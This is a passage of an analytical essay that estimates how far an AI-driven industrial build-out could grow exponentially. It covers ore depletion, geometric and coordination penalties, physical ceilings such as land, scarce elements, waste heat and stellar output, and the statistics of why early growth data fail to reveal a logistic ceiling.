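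The first disc of NASA's lunar factory is 60 metres in radius, and doubling its area within a year moves the rim outward by 25 metres. If the rim kept advancing 25 metres a year, after ten years the radius would be about 310 metres and the area 26 times the original, compared with 1,024 times if the area doubled every year.

The transport corridors that Freitas and Gilbreath suggested would also have to carry the inner factories' products out to the rim, and they would take up more of the disc as it widened. A better answer is to start new discs elsewhere. If every disc sends out one seed a year, the number of discs doubles annually, even though each disc grows only with the square of time. Expansion is therefore confined to the edge only when the system is kept in one piece, and a planner could avoid this limit until suitable sites ran out.

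### Poorer ore

Miners usually take rich and accessible deposits first, so each further tonne of metal requires more digging. Halving the metal content of the ore doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, but has little effect on smelting, because the crushed ore is first concentrated to a standard grade. The average copper content of mined ore fell from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In Chile it fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' total energy use rose by 46%, though that also depends on how much the mines produce.

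*The AI Industrial Explosion* projects this penalty from surveys of known deposits, assuming that mining capital per tonne rises in inverse proportion to ore grade. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy ten times as large would require roughly ten times as much cumulative extraction. The best remaining ore would then contain about 0.15% copper, and mining it would take 3.3 times as much capital per tonne as today. Over the first several doublings of the economy, the paper estimates two to three times as much capital per tonne for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about 1.5 times as much for iron and other ores.

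Together these increases lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. Metal mines are such a small part of all capital that even a twentyfold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the rate only to 0.75. Oil and gas matter much more, since a fivefold increase in their capital needs would lower the rate to 0.58, and a twentyfold increase would lower it to 0.23.

The small penalty for metals could still abruptly become large. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that copper and other scarce metals occur either in distinct ore minerals or as scattered atoms within common rock, with little in between. For copper, the boundary may lie near 0.1%, and extracting it from poorer rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If capital needs for this group of metals rose by the same factors and the metals had no substitutes, extending Binder's figures gives a growth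 rate between 0.63 and 0.22. Such a collapse is unlikely because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. But growth rates measured before mining reached the boundary would show almost no sign of it.

The ore penalty also differs from the others because it depends on the total amount ever mined. In an expanding economy, this total rises roughly in line with size. If growth stopped, the penalty would keep rising as long as lost metal had to be replaced.

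### Ageing machines

Maintenance normally takes a constant share of a growing system, so it slows growth but leaves it exponential. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if machines wore out in proportion to use instead of with age, the growth rate would be 0.025 per year lower at emergency running hours and 0.09 lower with plants running every hour of the week. Neither reduction depends on the system's size.

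However, rapid growth can hide future maintenance, as with the short-lived solar film. Suppose every machine lasts exactly 20 years. In a system that doubles annually, the machines due for replacement were built 20 doublings ago, so only about one new machine in a million replaces an old one. If growth slows to 10% a year, 14% of new machines are replacements, and at 5% a year, 37% are. Maintenance would deepen a slowdown that had started for some other reason, but it wouldn't start one. The size of the effect depends on how the machines age, and nobody has that data for equipment built to last a single year.

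### Crowding, coordination and the logistic curve

Straight-line damping arises when each factory tries to place new ones at random sites, whether or not those sites are free. If N of K suitable sites are occupied, a fraction 1 − N/K of the attempts succeed, and growth follows the logistic equation exactly. Seeds falling on a field spread in roughly this way. An AI planner with a map would send every new factory to a free site, so growth would continue at full speed until the sites ran out, unless the last sites were worse than the first.

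Coordination could produce the same equation. If each of N factories spends a small share h of its working time coordinating with each other factory, it loses about hN of its time in total, and the system's growth rate is r(1 − hN). Growth is then logistic, with a ceiling of 1/h factories. But large organisations use hierarchies so that units don't all have to deal with each other. If each manager supervises ten units and each higher manager supervises ten managers, management adds about 11% to the number of units at any size. A tenfold expansion adds one more layer, which may slow decisions slightly. Nobody has measured how much coordination slows growth in a large industrial system run by AI, so even the choice between these two models is conjecture.

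The next table gives the effect of a tenfold expansion on the growth rate, before upkeep.

| Effect of size | Exponent b | Change in growth rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer metal ores | 0.99 | −3% | Estimate from known deposits |
| Random crowding or pairwise coordination | Varies | −9% between 1% and 10% of the ceiling | Conjecture |
| All power sent to one place | 0.9, falling to 0.5 | −21% at first, −66% at continental size | Engineering estimate for the solar system alone |
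| Central supply network, as in animals | 2/3 to 3/4 | −54% to −44% | Measured in animals, conjecture for industry |
| Expansion only at the edge | 1/2 | −68% | Geometry, if the system stays in one piece |
| Exchange of knowledge, as in cities | 1.15 | +41% | Measured across cities, conjecture for machines |

The steep cost increases all come from layouts that a planner could change by using power locally, opening many mines or starting new sites. Poorer ore is harder to avoid, but it has little effect early on because other costs are much larger. A well-planned build-out might therefore grow almost exponentially for many doublings, then slow sharply when good sites or an essential ore run short. The logistic equation is a special case in which the proportional growth rate falls linearly with size, and it fits random crowding better than planned expansion.

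## Physical limits and how many doublings away they are

Even a build-out that keeps its full speed for a long time has to stop somewhere. Because growth compounds, the natural way to measure the distance to a ceiling is in doublings:

number of doublings = log₂(ceiling / present size)

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW; one terawatt is a trillion watts). A ceiling a thousand times higher is only ten doublings away. A logistic curve reaches its inflection after about the same number of initial doubling times. If the initial doubling time is one year, the third column of the table therefore also gives roughly the number of years until the inflection.

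| Ceiling | Power | Doublings from 18 TW | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium reserves | 61 TW | 1.8 | Solar film without caesium |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 1,300 TW | 6.1 | Another energy source |
| Solar film on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.4 | Better cells, panels at sea |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 6°C | 10,000 TW | 9.2 | Sunshades, industry in space |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 13.2 | Collectors in space |
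| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 44.3 | Other stars |

### Fossil fuels

Fuel is a stock, so it runs out when total consumption since the start equals the stock. If yearly use D grows at rate r, a stock R lasts for

number of doublings = log₂(1 + rR/D)

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate the world's coal, oil and gas resources at about 639,000 exajoules, nine-tenths of which is coal. The world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year from all sources, so these fuels could meet all demand for a thousand years at the present rate. If energy use doubled every year, they would last nine and a half years, or nine and a half doublings. At 15% growth they would last 33 years but allow only 7.2 doublings, because an economy that grows more slowly burns more fuel to reach a given size.

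The climate would suffer before fossil reserves ran out, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* warns of vast carbon dioxide emissions long before that point. Those reserves, the deposits that companies can profitably extract today, contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. The world burns roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and climate scientists usually expect about 1.65°C of warming per trillion tonnes. An economy that kept today's fuel mix and doubled annually would add 0.7°C of warming by its fifth doubling and a total of 1.5°C by its sixth, then exhaust the reserves a few weeks later.

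### Scarce elements

Binder's solar design uses little material per watt, but some of that material is rare. The next table gives the amounts needed at three sizes, in millions of tonnes. The last column is calculated from these amounts and the reserves.

| Element | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Doublings until reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 1.8 |
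| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 5.9 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 6.4 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 7.5 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* concludes that demand for caesium and iodine exceeds reserves at around 100 TW, that tin becomes a limit near 1,000 TW, and that copper becomes a limit only once panels cover most of the land. The copper figures don't support the last claim. Copper reserves run out at about 1,100 TW, less than a fifth of the way to full land cover, and even the larger estimate of all known copper resources, 1,500 million tonnes, is enough for only 1,700 TW.

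The elements that run short first have substitutes or other sources. Seawater contains far more iodine than the design could ever use, though extracting it would cost more. The design uses caesium only in the light-absorbing layer, and other recipes for that layer should work without it. If a caesium-free film were a tenth less efficient, the land ceiling would fall by only 0.15 doublings.

Recycling also matters because the film lasts a year. In a system that doubles annually, discarding worn-out film would double the total amount of each element used and bring each element's limit one doubling closer. The waste would be much worse after growth stopped, because replacing the film would use the whole installed amount again every year.

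These figures cover the power system alone. People have mined roughly 700 million tonnes of copper, and most of it is still in use. If the rest of the economy needed copper in proportion to its size, present reserves would last for only 1.3 doublings. Miners could turn to lower-grade ore, at little extra cost at first, but motor and wiring manufacturers would have to start replacing copper with aluminium long before the solar grid ran short of copper.

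### Land and sunlight

The film delivers about 40 watts per square metre, so covering the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land with it would supply about 6,000 TW. That is 333 times the 18 TW used today, or 8.4 doublings. Replacing that 18 TW would take an area the size of Sweden.

The 6,000 TW figure is generous because it counts Antarctica and the Amazon as good solar sites. The Sahara alone would provide about 370 TW, which is 4.4 doublings away. Covering the oceans as well, at the same yield, would raise the total to 20,000 TW, less than two doublings above the land figure.

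Forethought expresses the ceiling as a number of robots. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human body runs on 100 watts, so 5% of the sunlight could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as people, or about 12,000 for every person alive. That 5% is 10,000 TW, more than Binder's film would deliver from all the land on Earth.

That ceiling is 9.1 doublings away measured in power, but 30 measured in robots, because fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when the note appeared. Forethought uses the robot figure to estimate how fast robots could multiply by the time they reach the ceiling, and its middle estimate is a doubling time of a few hours. But steelworks and power stations already exist in large numbers and would have only about nine doublings in which to improve. If their doubling time started at one year and halved with every three doublings, it would fall to about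 six weeks. Forethought calls these other kinds of capital a big uncertainty in its calculation.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the resulting rise in temperature, ΔT, from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

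T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, 288 kelvin (15°C). S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Today Q is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

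Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds: a rapid warming of 6°C, which might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and a warming of 42°C, which could cause the planet to lose its water. For 6°C, the equation gives Q = 20 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that is about 10,000 TW, or 9.2 doublings from today. For 42°C, the answer is 88,000 TW, or 12.3 doublings. The two thresholds are about two centuries apart at 1% growth a year, but only three years apart if output doubles annually.

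The model leaves out most of the ways clouds, ice and water vapour amplify warming. Balbi and Lingam checked it against a climate simulation of industrial regions in 2100, which gave 0.44 to 0.54°C of warming where the model gave 0.36°C. With an error of that size, growth would reach the thresholds about half a doubling sooner.

Sunlight heats the Earth with or without solar panels, so panels add heat only if they are darker than the ground they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they absorb, but this assumes that they turn all of that light into useful power.

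Real panels lose most of that advantage. Suppose desert ground reflects 30% of the light and the film reflects 10%. Under 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the film absorbs 40 watts more than the ground would and delivers 40 watts of electricity, so each watt of electricity warms the planet as much as a watt from a fusion reactor would. Covering all land with such film would warm the Earth by about 3.5°C. Paler panels would add less heat, and panels on the dark ocean would add little.

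### Testing a forecast of five limits

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when exponentially growing energy use would reach five successive limits. The time to each limit is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the required expansion. Dividing k by 0.69 gives the number of doublings. The table shows their results for 15% growth and adds the case of annual doubling.

| Limit | Doublings at 15% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years with annual doubling |
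|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13.1 | 61 | 13 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 14.4 | 67 | 14 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans runs out | 31.7 | 147 | 34 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44.1 | 204 | 44 |
| Expansion would have to outrun light | 51.2 | 237 | 45 |

The doubling counts are more reliable than the dates. The 15% rate describes recent growth in data centres, which Nachtrieb and Smith equate with AI and which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their formula applies that rate to all 633 exajoules of world energy use from the start. Data centres use only about 1.7 exajoules, and starting from that figure would delay the waste-heat limit by some 40 years. In a separate simulation in their paper, AI grows at 15% and everything else at 2%, and solar panels do not cover the Earth until around 2100. Both calculations assume fixed growth rates, although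 Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices could slow AI's expansion.

The waste-heat limit is also off by about one doubling. A k of 10 implies a starting temperature near 255 kelvin, at which the Earth radiates to space. The surface is warmer, at 288 kelvin, because the atmosphere traps heat. Starting from 288 lowers k from 10 to 9.3 and the waiting time from 67 years to 62.

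The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) calls the 67 years to boiling an upper bound, since the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C. The same 15% growth would reach the 6°C threshold in 42 years.

An Earth-based economy would overheat long before it ran out of fusion fuel. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply 10,000 TW for about 48 million years.

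### A second curve above the first

A ceiling can also move. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, replace the fixed K of the logistic equation with one that itself rises along an S-curve as a new technology spreads:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t))

Growth then comes in pulses, slowing as the system approaches the first ceiling and speeding up again when the ceiling rises. Meyer and Ausubel find two such pulses in the populations of England and Japan. Two countries are thin evidence, especially since a model with a movable ceiling can fit many curves, but the mechanism is plausible. Bradshaw (2026) makes the related point that humans are the "ultimate ecosystem engineers", which complicates any estimate of how many people the Earth can support.

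The largest such step for a build-out would be into space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury, which would deliver about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of the power goes to launching material, which takes five years to become working collectors. The machines use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

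By their figures, a collector takes about three days to collect the energy used to launch and process its material. If new collectors started work immediately, the system could double every two days. Putting the five-year wait into the delay formula gives a doubling time of about eight months, nearly all of it due to the wait.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* objects that the launch machinery would melt. If all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. The project would reach this heat limit about two decades in. After that, the planet could absorb no more power and the launch rate would stop rising, so growth would be linear. If the surface were held at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where rock and iron melt, the work would take about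 850 years.

The post suggests moving on to the asteroids, which are far apart and can shed heat more easily. Their total mass is less than a hundredth of Mercury's, but half of it would provide 28 grams per square metre over the same sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a film of about 8 grams per square metre on a stiffer frame, so the asteroids might be enough.

Total growth could slow for years after industry on Earth nears its limit and before industry in space is large enough to affect the total. Suppose Earth's industry approaches 6,000 TW along a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of one year, and a 3-gigawatt space industry starts at the same time and also doubles annually. In year 12, industry on Earth has reached 92% of its ceiling and space supplies only 0.2% of the total. Over the next five and a half years, total power rises by less than a fifth, which would look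 like a lasting plateau to anyone who measured only the total. Space industry then outgrows industry on Earth, and the total returns to annual doubling.

The gap would be longer for the solar satellites built from Mars. Even if they matched the world's 2019 power use within fifty years, as *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* projects, they would add only 0.3% to an Earth-based industry that had already reached 6,000 TW.

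### Why light ends exponential growth

Beyond the Sun's output, growth needs other stars. If they are evenly spread, the energy within reach is proportional to the cube of the radius X of the region that machines have settled. A small percentage increase in X then raises the energy by three times that percentage, so a boundary moving outward at speed v gives a growth rate of

g = 3v/X

Since v cannot exceed the speed of light, g cannot exceed 3/X per year, with X in light years. At 100 light years the maximum is 3% a year, and at 1,000 it is 0.3%. At a constant speed, energy grows only with the cube of time, as in any cloud of factories that expands at its surface. Starting new sites far away avoids this slowdown on Earth but not at this scale, because the machines that build the sites can't travel faster than light.

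For annual doubling, the formula gives a radius of 4.3 light years, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. An economy still doubling every year when it captured the Sun's output would therefore have to slow down almost immediately. An economy growing 1% a year could keep up that rate out to a radius of 300 light years.

The number of galaxies that probes can reach is also finite, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies.

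### Limits that people choose

Physics fixes the Sun's output, the speed of light and the rate at which a warm planet radiates, but people choose how much land to give up for solar panels and how much warming to accept. If governments allowed panels on only 1% of land, the ceiling would be 60 TW, 1.7 doublings away. If they limited warming from waste heat to 0.1°C, it would be about 170 TW, 3.2 doublings away. Either rule would stop growth on Earth years before the physical limits did.

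Balbi and Lingam describe three futures for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. It could collapse, choose to stop growing, or choose to move industry into space. They also mention shading the planet, which would offset some of the heat but leave less sunlight for solar power.

Limits on land and heat would not hold equally well. Each government could cover its own deserts without asking anyone. Waste heat warms every country, so limiting it would require the largest producers to agree. Each would have an incentive to exceed the limit because it would keep all of its output while sharing the warming with everyone else.

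## Statistical studies of why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Physics sets several possible ceilings for a build-out, but a list of them doesn't show which will stop growth first, or whether an unforeseen shortage will stop it sooner. Growth data contain some information about the ceiling, because a logistic system's percentage growth rate falls slightly from the first day. Biologists, epidemiologists and forecasters have tested how much can be learned from such data, often using simulations in which they knew the true ceiling. They can usually estimate the initial growth rate early, but can rarely estimate the ceiling until the system is close to its inflection point.

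The earlier example system, which started at size 1 with a ceiling of 100 and a one-year doubling time, had reached 7.5 after three years. If the ceiling were 200 instead, the size would be 7.7, only 3% more. If the starting growth rate were 10% higher, with the ceiling still at 100, the size would be 9.0, or 21% more. Figures accurate to within 5% can therefore narrow down the growth rate, but cannot distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 200.

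### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the available data, with their errors and gaps, narrow it to a useful range. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) explain in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* that more or better data can solve a practical identifiability problem, while a structural one may require a different model.

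Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, give a simple example of a structural problem. They add a death rate δ to the logistic equation for a layer of growing cells:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − δN

With r = 0.45 per hour, δ = 0.15 and K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre, the population initially grows at 0.30 per hour and levels off at 2,600. But r = 0.30, δ = 0 and K = 2,600 give exactly the same curve, and so do r = 0.60, δ = 0.30 and K = 5,200. Counting cells more often or more carefully can't distinguish these cases, because the curve depends only on r − δ and K(1 − δ/r).

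In a build-out, δ would be the rate at which machines wear out. Two industrial systems could have identical growth histories even if one loses a third of its new capital to wear and the other loses none, so past growth alone would not show which is which. Halving the rate of wear would raise the first system's ceiling by a quarter, from 2,600 to 3,250 in the units of the example, but would not change the second's.

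In the plain logistic equation, three error-free readings taken at any stage determine r, K and the starting size. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) proves that six growth models, including generalised forms of the logistic, are structurally identifiable. Such proofs assume that the system follows the chosen equation.

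### Curves that coincide up to half the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption by using their damping function that has no effect until a curve reaches half its ceiling. They plot curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four follow the same exponential until the curve with the lowest ceiling departs from it at 0.25, and the other three stay together until 0.5. With this function, even infinitely many perfect readings taken before a curve reaches half its ceiling would not help locate that ceiling.

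An observer at the inflection point would still be unsure of the final size. Sandberg and colleagues also draw four curves that share the same history up to an inflection at size 0.5 and then slow down at different rates. Setting their damping functions to zero gives ceilings of 0.67, 0.75, 0.83 and 1. From the inflection, the system might therefore still grow by anywhere from a third to 100%.

A sudden change in damping arises easily when a system expands into different kinds of territory. Sandberg and colleagues simulate an epidemic in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. Two versions of the epidemic, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods, produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply, so any forecast based on case numbers before then would have been the same for both.

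An industrial system would probably use its best sites first. If a tenth of all suitable sites have flat ground, good ore and a port nearby, a forecaster can't learn from growth on those sites how hard it is to build on the others. Fitting a logistic curve to the early figures still produces a number for the ceiling, but that number comes from the assumed shape of the curve, a result Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

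### Why fitted inflections land near the present

Logistic fits to early data also tend to place the inflection too soon and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulate another epidemic and repeatedly fit a logistic curve to the cases so far. Until the real inflection arrives, the estimated inflection stays close to the date of the latest fit. They note that early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current size, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. They blame this effect for a long series of premature forecasts, including some of peak oil.

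The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, probably because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential, so all distant ceilings fit about equally well. If the latest readings happen to be low, the data seem to bend, and only a curve with a nearby inflection bends that much. If they happen to be high, the best fit has no ceiling, and the estimate rises to whatever maximum the analyst allowed.

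Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, provide a clear case of an estimate that runs up to the maximum. They simulate epidemics with the equation

dC/dt = rCᵖ(1 − C/K)

where C is the number of cases so far, r is 0.16, p is 0.98 and K is 20,000. Growth is very nearly logistic. They add random errors to the number of new cases, fit the same equation to the first 20, 30 or more units of time, and repeat the experiment 500 times for each setting.

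The estimate of the growth rate r from the first 20 units of time is 0.162, almost exactly right. The estimate of the ceiling K is 967,082, about 48 times the true value of 20,000 and close to the search limit of 1,000,000. The 95% confidence interval for K runs from 12,766 to 991,896. With larger random errors, it runs from about 73,000 to 958,000 and excludes the true value.

Solving their equation shows that each epidemic had reached only 0.6% of its ceiling by time 20, so the failure is unsurprising. Karami and colleagues measure uncertainty by the ratio of the upper end of the confidence interval to the lower end. Their threshold is a ratio below ten, which is loose enough to accept an interval whose top is nine times its bottom. The estimate of the ceiling first meets this threshold with 50 units of data when the errors are small, and with 60 when they are larger. The epidemic has reached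 28% of its ceiling by then in the first case and 60% in the second. The inflection falls between these two points, at about time 57.

These experiments are also easier than real forecasting, because Karami and colleagues fit the same equation that generated the data. When they apply it to San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, they restrict the ceiling to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases. They base that range on the epidemic's final size, which nobody could have known while it was spreading.

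### Five noisy readings, repeated 500 times

If the growth rate is easy to estimate and the ceiling isn't, knowing the growth rate from another source might help estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues test this with a logistic curve whose ceiling and growth rate are both 1 and whose inflection comes at time 0. They take five readings, at times −5 to −1, and add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimate the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts by treating a range of values as equally likely and reweights them according to the data. They repeat this procedure 500 times.

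| | Growth rate unknown | Growth rate known |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the ceiling (true value 1) | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Typical error of a single estimate | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing the growth rate gives better estimates, since the average estimate is much closer to the truth. But a forecaster gets only one set of data, and the typical error from a single set is about the same whether or not the growth rate is known. The last row measures this error by combining the error of the average with the spread of the estimates.

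The starting range weakens the experiment further. The procedure starts by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the true value is the midpoint. An analyst who ignored the five readings and reported the midpoint would have been exactly right all 500 times. With a range from 0 to 20, the estimates would probably have been much too high, as Karami and colleagues' estimates were when they allowed ceilings of up to a million.

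The readings contain little information because the typical error is larger than each of the first three true values (the five are 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.12 and 0.27). The experiment is a fair test of very poor data, but industrial statistics should be better. Their errors are also more likely to be a percentage of the total than a fixed amount, which makes early readings more useful.

### Errors measured in units or in per cent

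*Distinguishing logistic curves*, a short blog post, uses two graphs to argue for pessimism about telling the curves apart early. It plots the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) up to its inflection, next to the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). The curves look almost the same, differing by at most 2% of the ceiling over the last four units of time before the inflection. Yet the exponential's growth rate is 0.69, while the logistic curve's starts at 1, so a forecaster who trusted the exponential would get the early growth rate wrong as well as the future.

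The curves are much easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale. Three units of time before the inflection, the exponential is 36% above the logistic curve, and four units before it is 79% above. An ordinary graph hides these gaps because both curves are close to zero there. An observer with a long enough record could easily rule out this exponential if every reading were accurate to within 5%.

The graphs are therefore convincing for data with errors of a fixed size, such as a survey that can miss a few thousand machines whether the total is ten thousand or a million. They exaggerate the difficulty when errors are proportional to the total. With either kind of error, the curves are harder to tell apart if the data stop at a quarter of the ceiling. Over the same stretch, the post's second exponential differs from the logistic curve by no more than about 0.4% of the ceiling, and it is only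 19% too high at the start.

### What a good fit proves

By 1940, biologists had fitted logistic curves to many kinds of population and organism, and some treated the close fits as evidence of a law. That year, in *On the Logistic Law of Growth and Its Empirical Verifications in Biology*, the mathematician William Feller pointed out that other S-shaped curves fit the same observations as well or better. In a later textbook he added that researchers had found logistic growth in both the height and the weight of the same organisms, which is inconsistent if weight rises with the cube of height. If height follows a logistic curve, weight then has its inflection at 42% of its ceiling, whereas a logistic curve has its inflection at 50%.

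One of the alternatives he mentioned is the running total of a bell curve. With suitable scaling, it never differs from the logistic curve by more than 1% of the ceiling, so hardly any real data set could separate the two by overall fit. But at 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is 58% higher than the logistic curve's, and that rate falls from the start. A close fit to a system's whole history therefore doesn't show whether the system ever grew exponentially.

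Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, find the same problem in models of tumours. They simulate 22 daily measurements of a tumour's radius, using a model in which cells at the centre run out of nutrients and die, and add errors of 20 micrometres. They then fit several models to the data, from a two-parameter logistic curve to a spatial model with eight parameters. The fitted curves look identical. When the errors are realistically large, a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters can't separate most of the models either.

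The logistic model has no term for nutrients, so a good fit does not show why the tumour stops growing. For an industrial system, the cause of a plateau matters more than the shape of the curve, because a plateau caused by a copper shortage ends when engineers switch to aluminium, whereas one caused by waste heat would remain. The logistic model could fit both equally well.

Some results on identifiability are more optimistic, but they mostly use data from the whole curve. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, simulated many logistic curves with random errors and tabulated the expected error in the ceiling for different amounts of data and sizes of error. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each reading is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true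 value, with 90% confidence.

The rule is useful for a system known to have passed its inflection. Before that, it is circular, because you can't know that the data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues object on similar grounds to a suggestion that epidemic forecasts become reliable once an epidemic reaches a third of its final size. Debecker and Modis also drew their data from true logistic curves, so their tables don't include error from choosing the wrong curve.

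Liyanage and colleagues report that growth models are practically identifiable even with errors of 20%. They fit curves to outbreaks of monkeypox, Ebola and Covid-19, then generate 1,000 artificial data sets at each of four error levels and fit those. The monkeypox data run well past the peak, which makes the ceiling easier to estimate, but the reported precision is still hard to believe. With errors of 5%, the confidence interval for a ceiling of 29,000 cases is less than one case wide. Weekly counts that are each off by about 5% could not determine the total that closely, so the simulated errors were probably fractions of a single case. Their definition of identifiability is also generous, since a parameter counts as weakly identifiable if its average error is up to ten times the error in the data. With errors of 20%, a ceiling would meet that standard even if its estimates were, on average,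 three times the true value.

The timing of readings can matter more than their number. Sharp and colleagues simulate the regrowth of a coral reef, with 30 readings divided between two or three dates. Readings from the early and middle dates leave an "extremely wide" region of possible growth rates and ceilings, even though the coral has regrown to 83% of its ceiling by the middle date. The early readings, at 10% of the ceiling, may contain no information about the ceiling. With readings from only the middle and late dates, they can't determine the growth rate and the starting size.

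### How soon an observer could notice a slowdown

For a build-out, the practical question is whether annual statistics would show the slowdown in time to act on it. Suppose again that the system starts at 1% of its ceiling, with r at 0.69 per year, and that statisticians publish its size once a year with an independent error of 5%. Each annual growth rate is calculated from two of these figures, so its uncertainty is √2 × 5%, or about 7 percentage points.

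On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls short of r by rN/K. At one eighth of the ceiling the shortfall is about 9 percentage points, barely more than the error. At a quarter of the ceiling it is about 17 points, but the inflection is then only 1.6 years away. Annual statistics would show a smaller shortfall, about 6 points at one eighth of the ceiling and 13 at a quarter, because they average growth over the past year, when the system was smaller.

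An observer can do better by using all the years together. The table assumes a statistical test that compares the whole record with the best-fitting exponential and has a 5% false-alarm rate when growth really is exponential. It also assumes that the observer knows the size of the errors and what kind of slowdown to look for.

| Years since start | Share of ceiling | Years until inflection | Shortfall in last year's growth rate | Chance that the test detects the slowdown |
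|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 3.6 | 4 points | 9% |
| 4 | 14% | 2.6 | 7 points | 19% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.6 | 13 points | 57% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.6 | 22 points | 98% |

The chance of detection is so low in the early years partly because the observer doesn't know the true starting growth rate. After four years, the best-fitting exponential has a growth rate of 0.66 instead of the true 0.69. This slightly lower rate accounts for most of the slowdown, so only the remaining curvature is evidence of a ceiling.

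Detecting a slowdown is also easier than locating the ceiling. After five years, every ceiling from about half the true one to infinity fits the record acceptably. The lowest of these would place the inflection at that moment, while an infinite ceiling would mean no inflection at all. After seven years, five months past the inflection, the system would be at 56% of its ceiling, and the fitted ceiling would be within about 22% of the true one with 90% confidence. That roughly matches the rule of Debecker and Modis.

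A system whose costs rise early, such as one tied to a central supply network, would give more warning of the ceiling. A well-planned expansion that avoids those costs until it runs out of something essential could give even less.

### Learning that hides the slowdown

So far r has been constant, but in a real build-out engineers would keep improving the machines, so r would rise while 1 − N/K fell. Output figures show only the product of the two, which is the growth rate. To keep that rate at 0.69, r would have to reach 0.92 at a quarter of the ceiling, 1.39 at half and 2.77 at three quarters. Output would then look exponential even as it approached the ceiling.

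Nobody should expect the two effects to cancel exactly. But they can come close enough to fool an observer for a critical stretch. Forethought's figure for the whole economy has the growth rate doubling with every three doublings in size, which makes r proportional to the cube root of N. Combining that with logistic damping gives

g = cN^(1/3)(1 − N/K)

where c is a constant. The next table sets c so that the growth rate peaks at 0.69 per year.

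| Share of ceiling | Reduction due to damping | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.45 |
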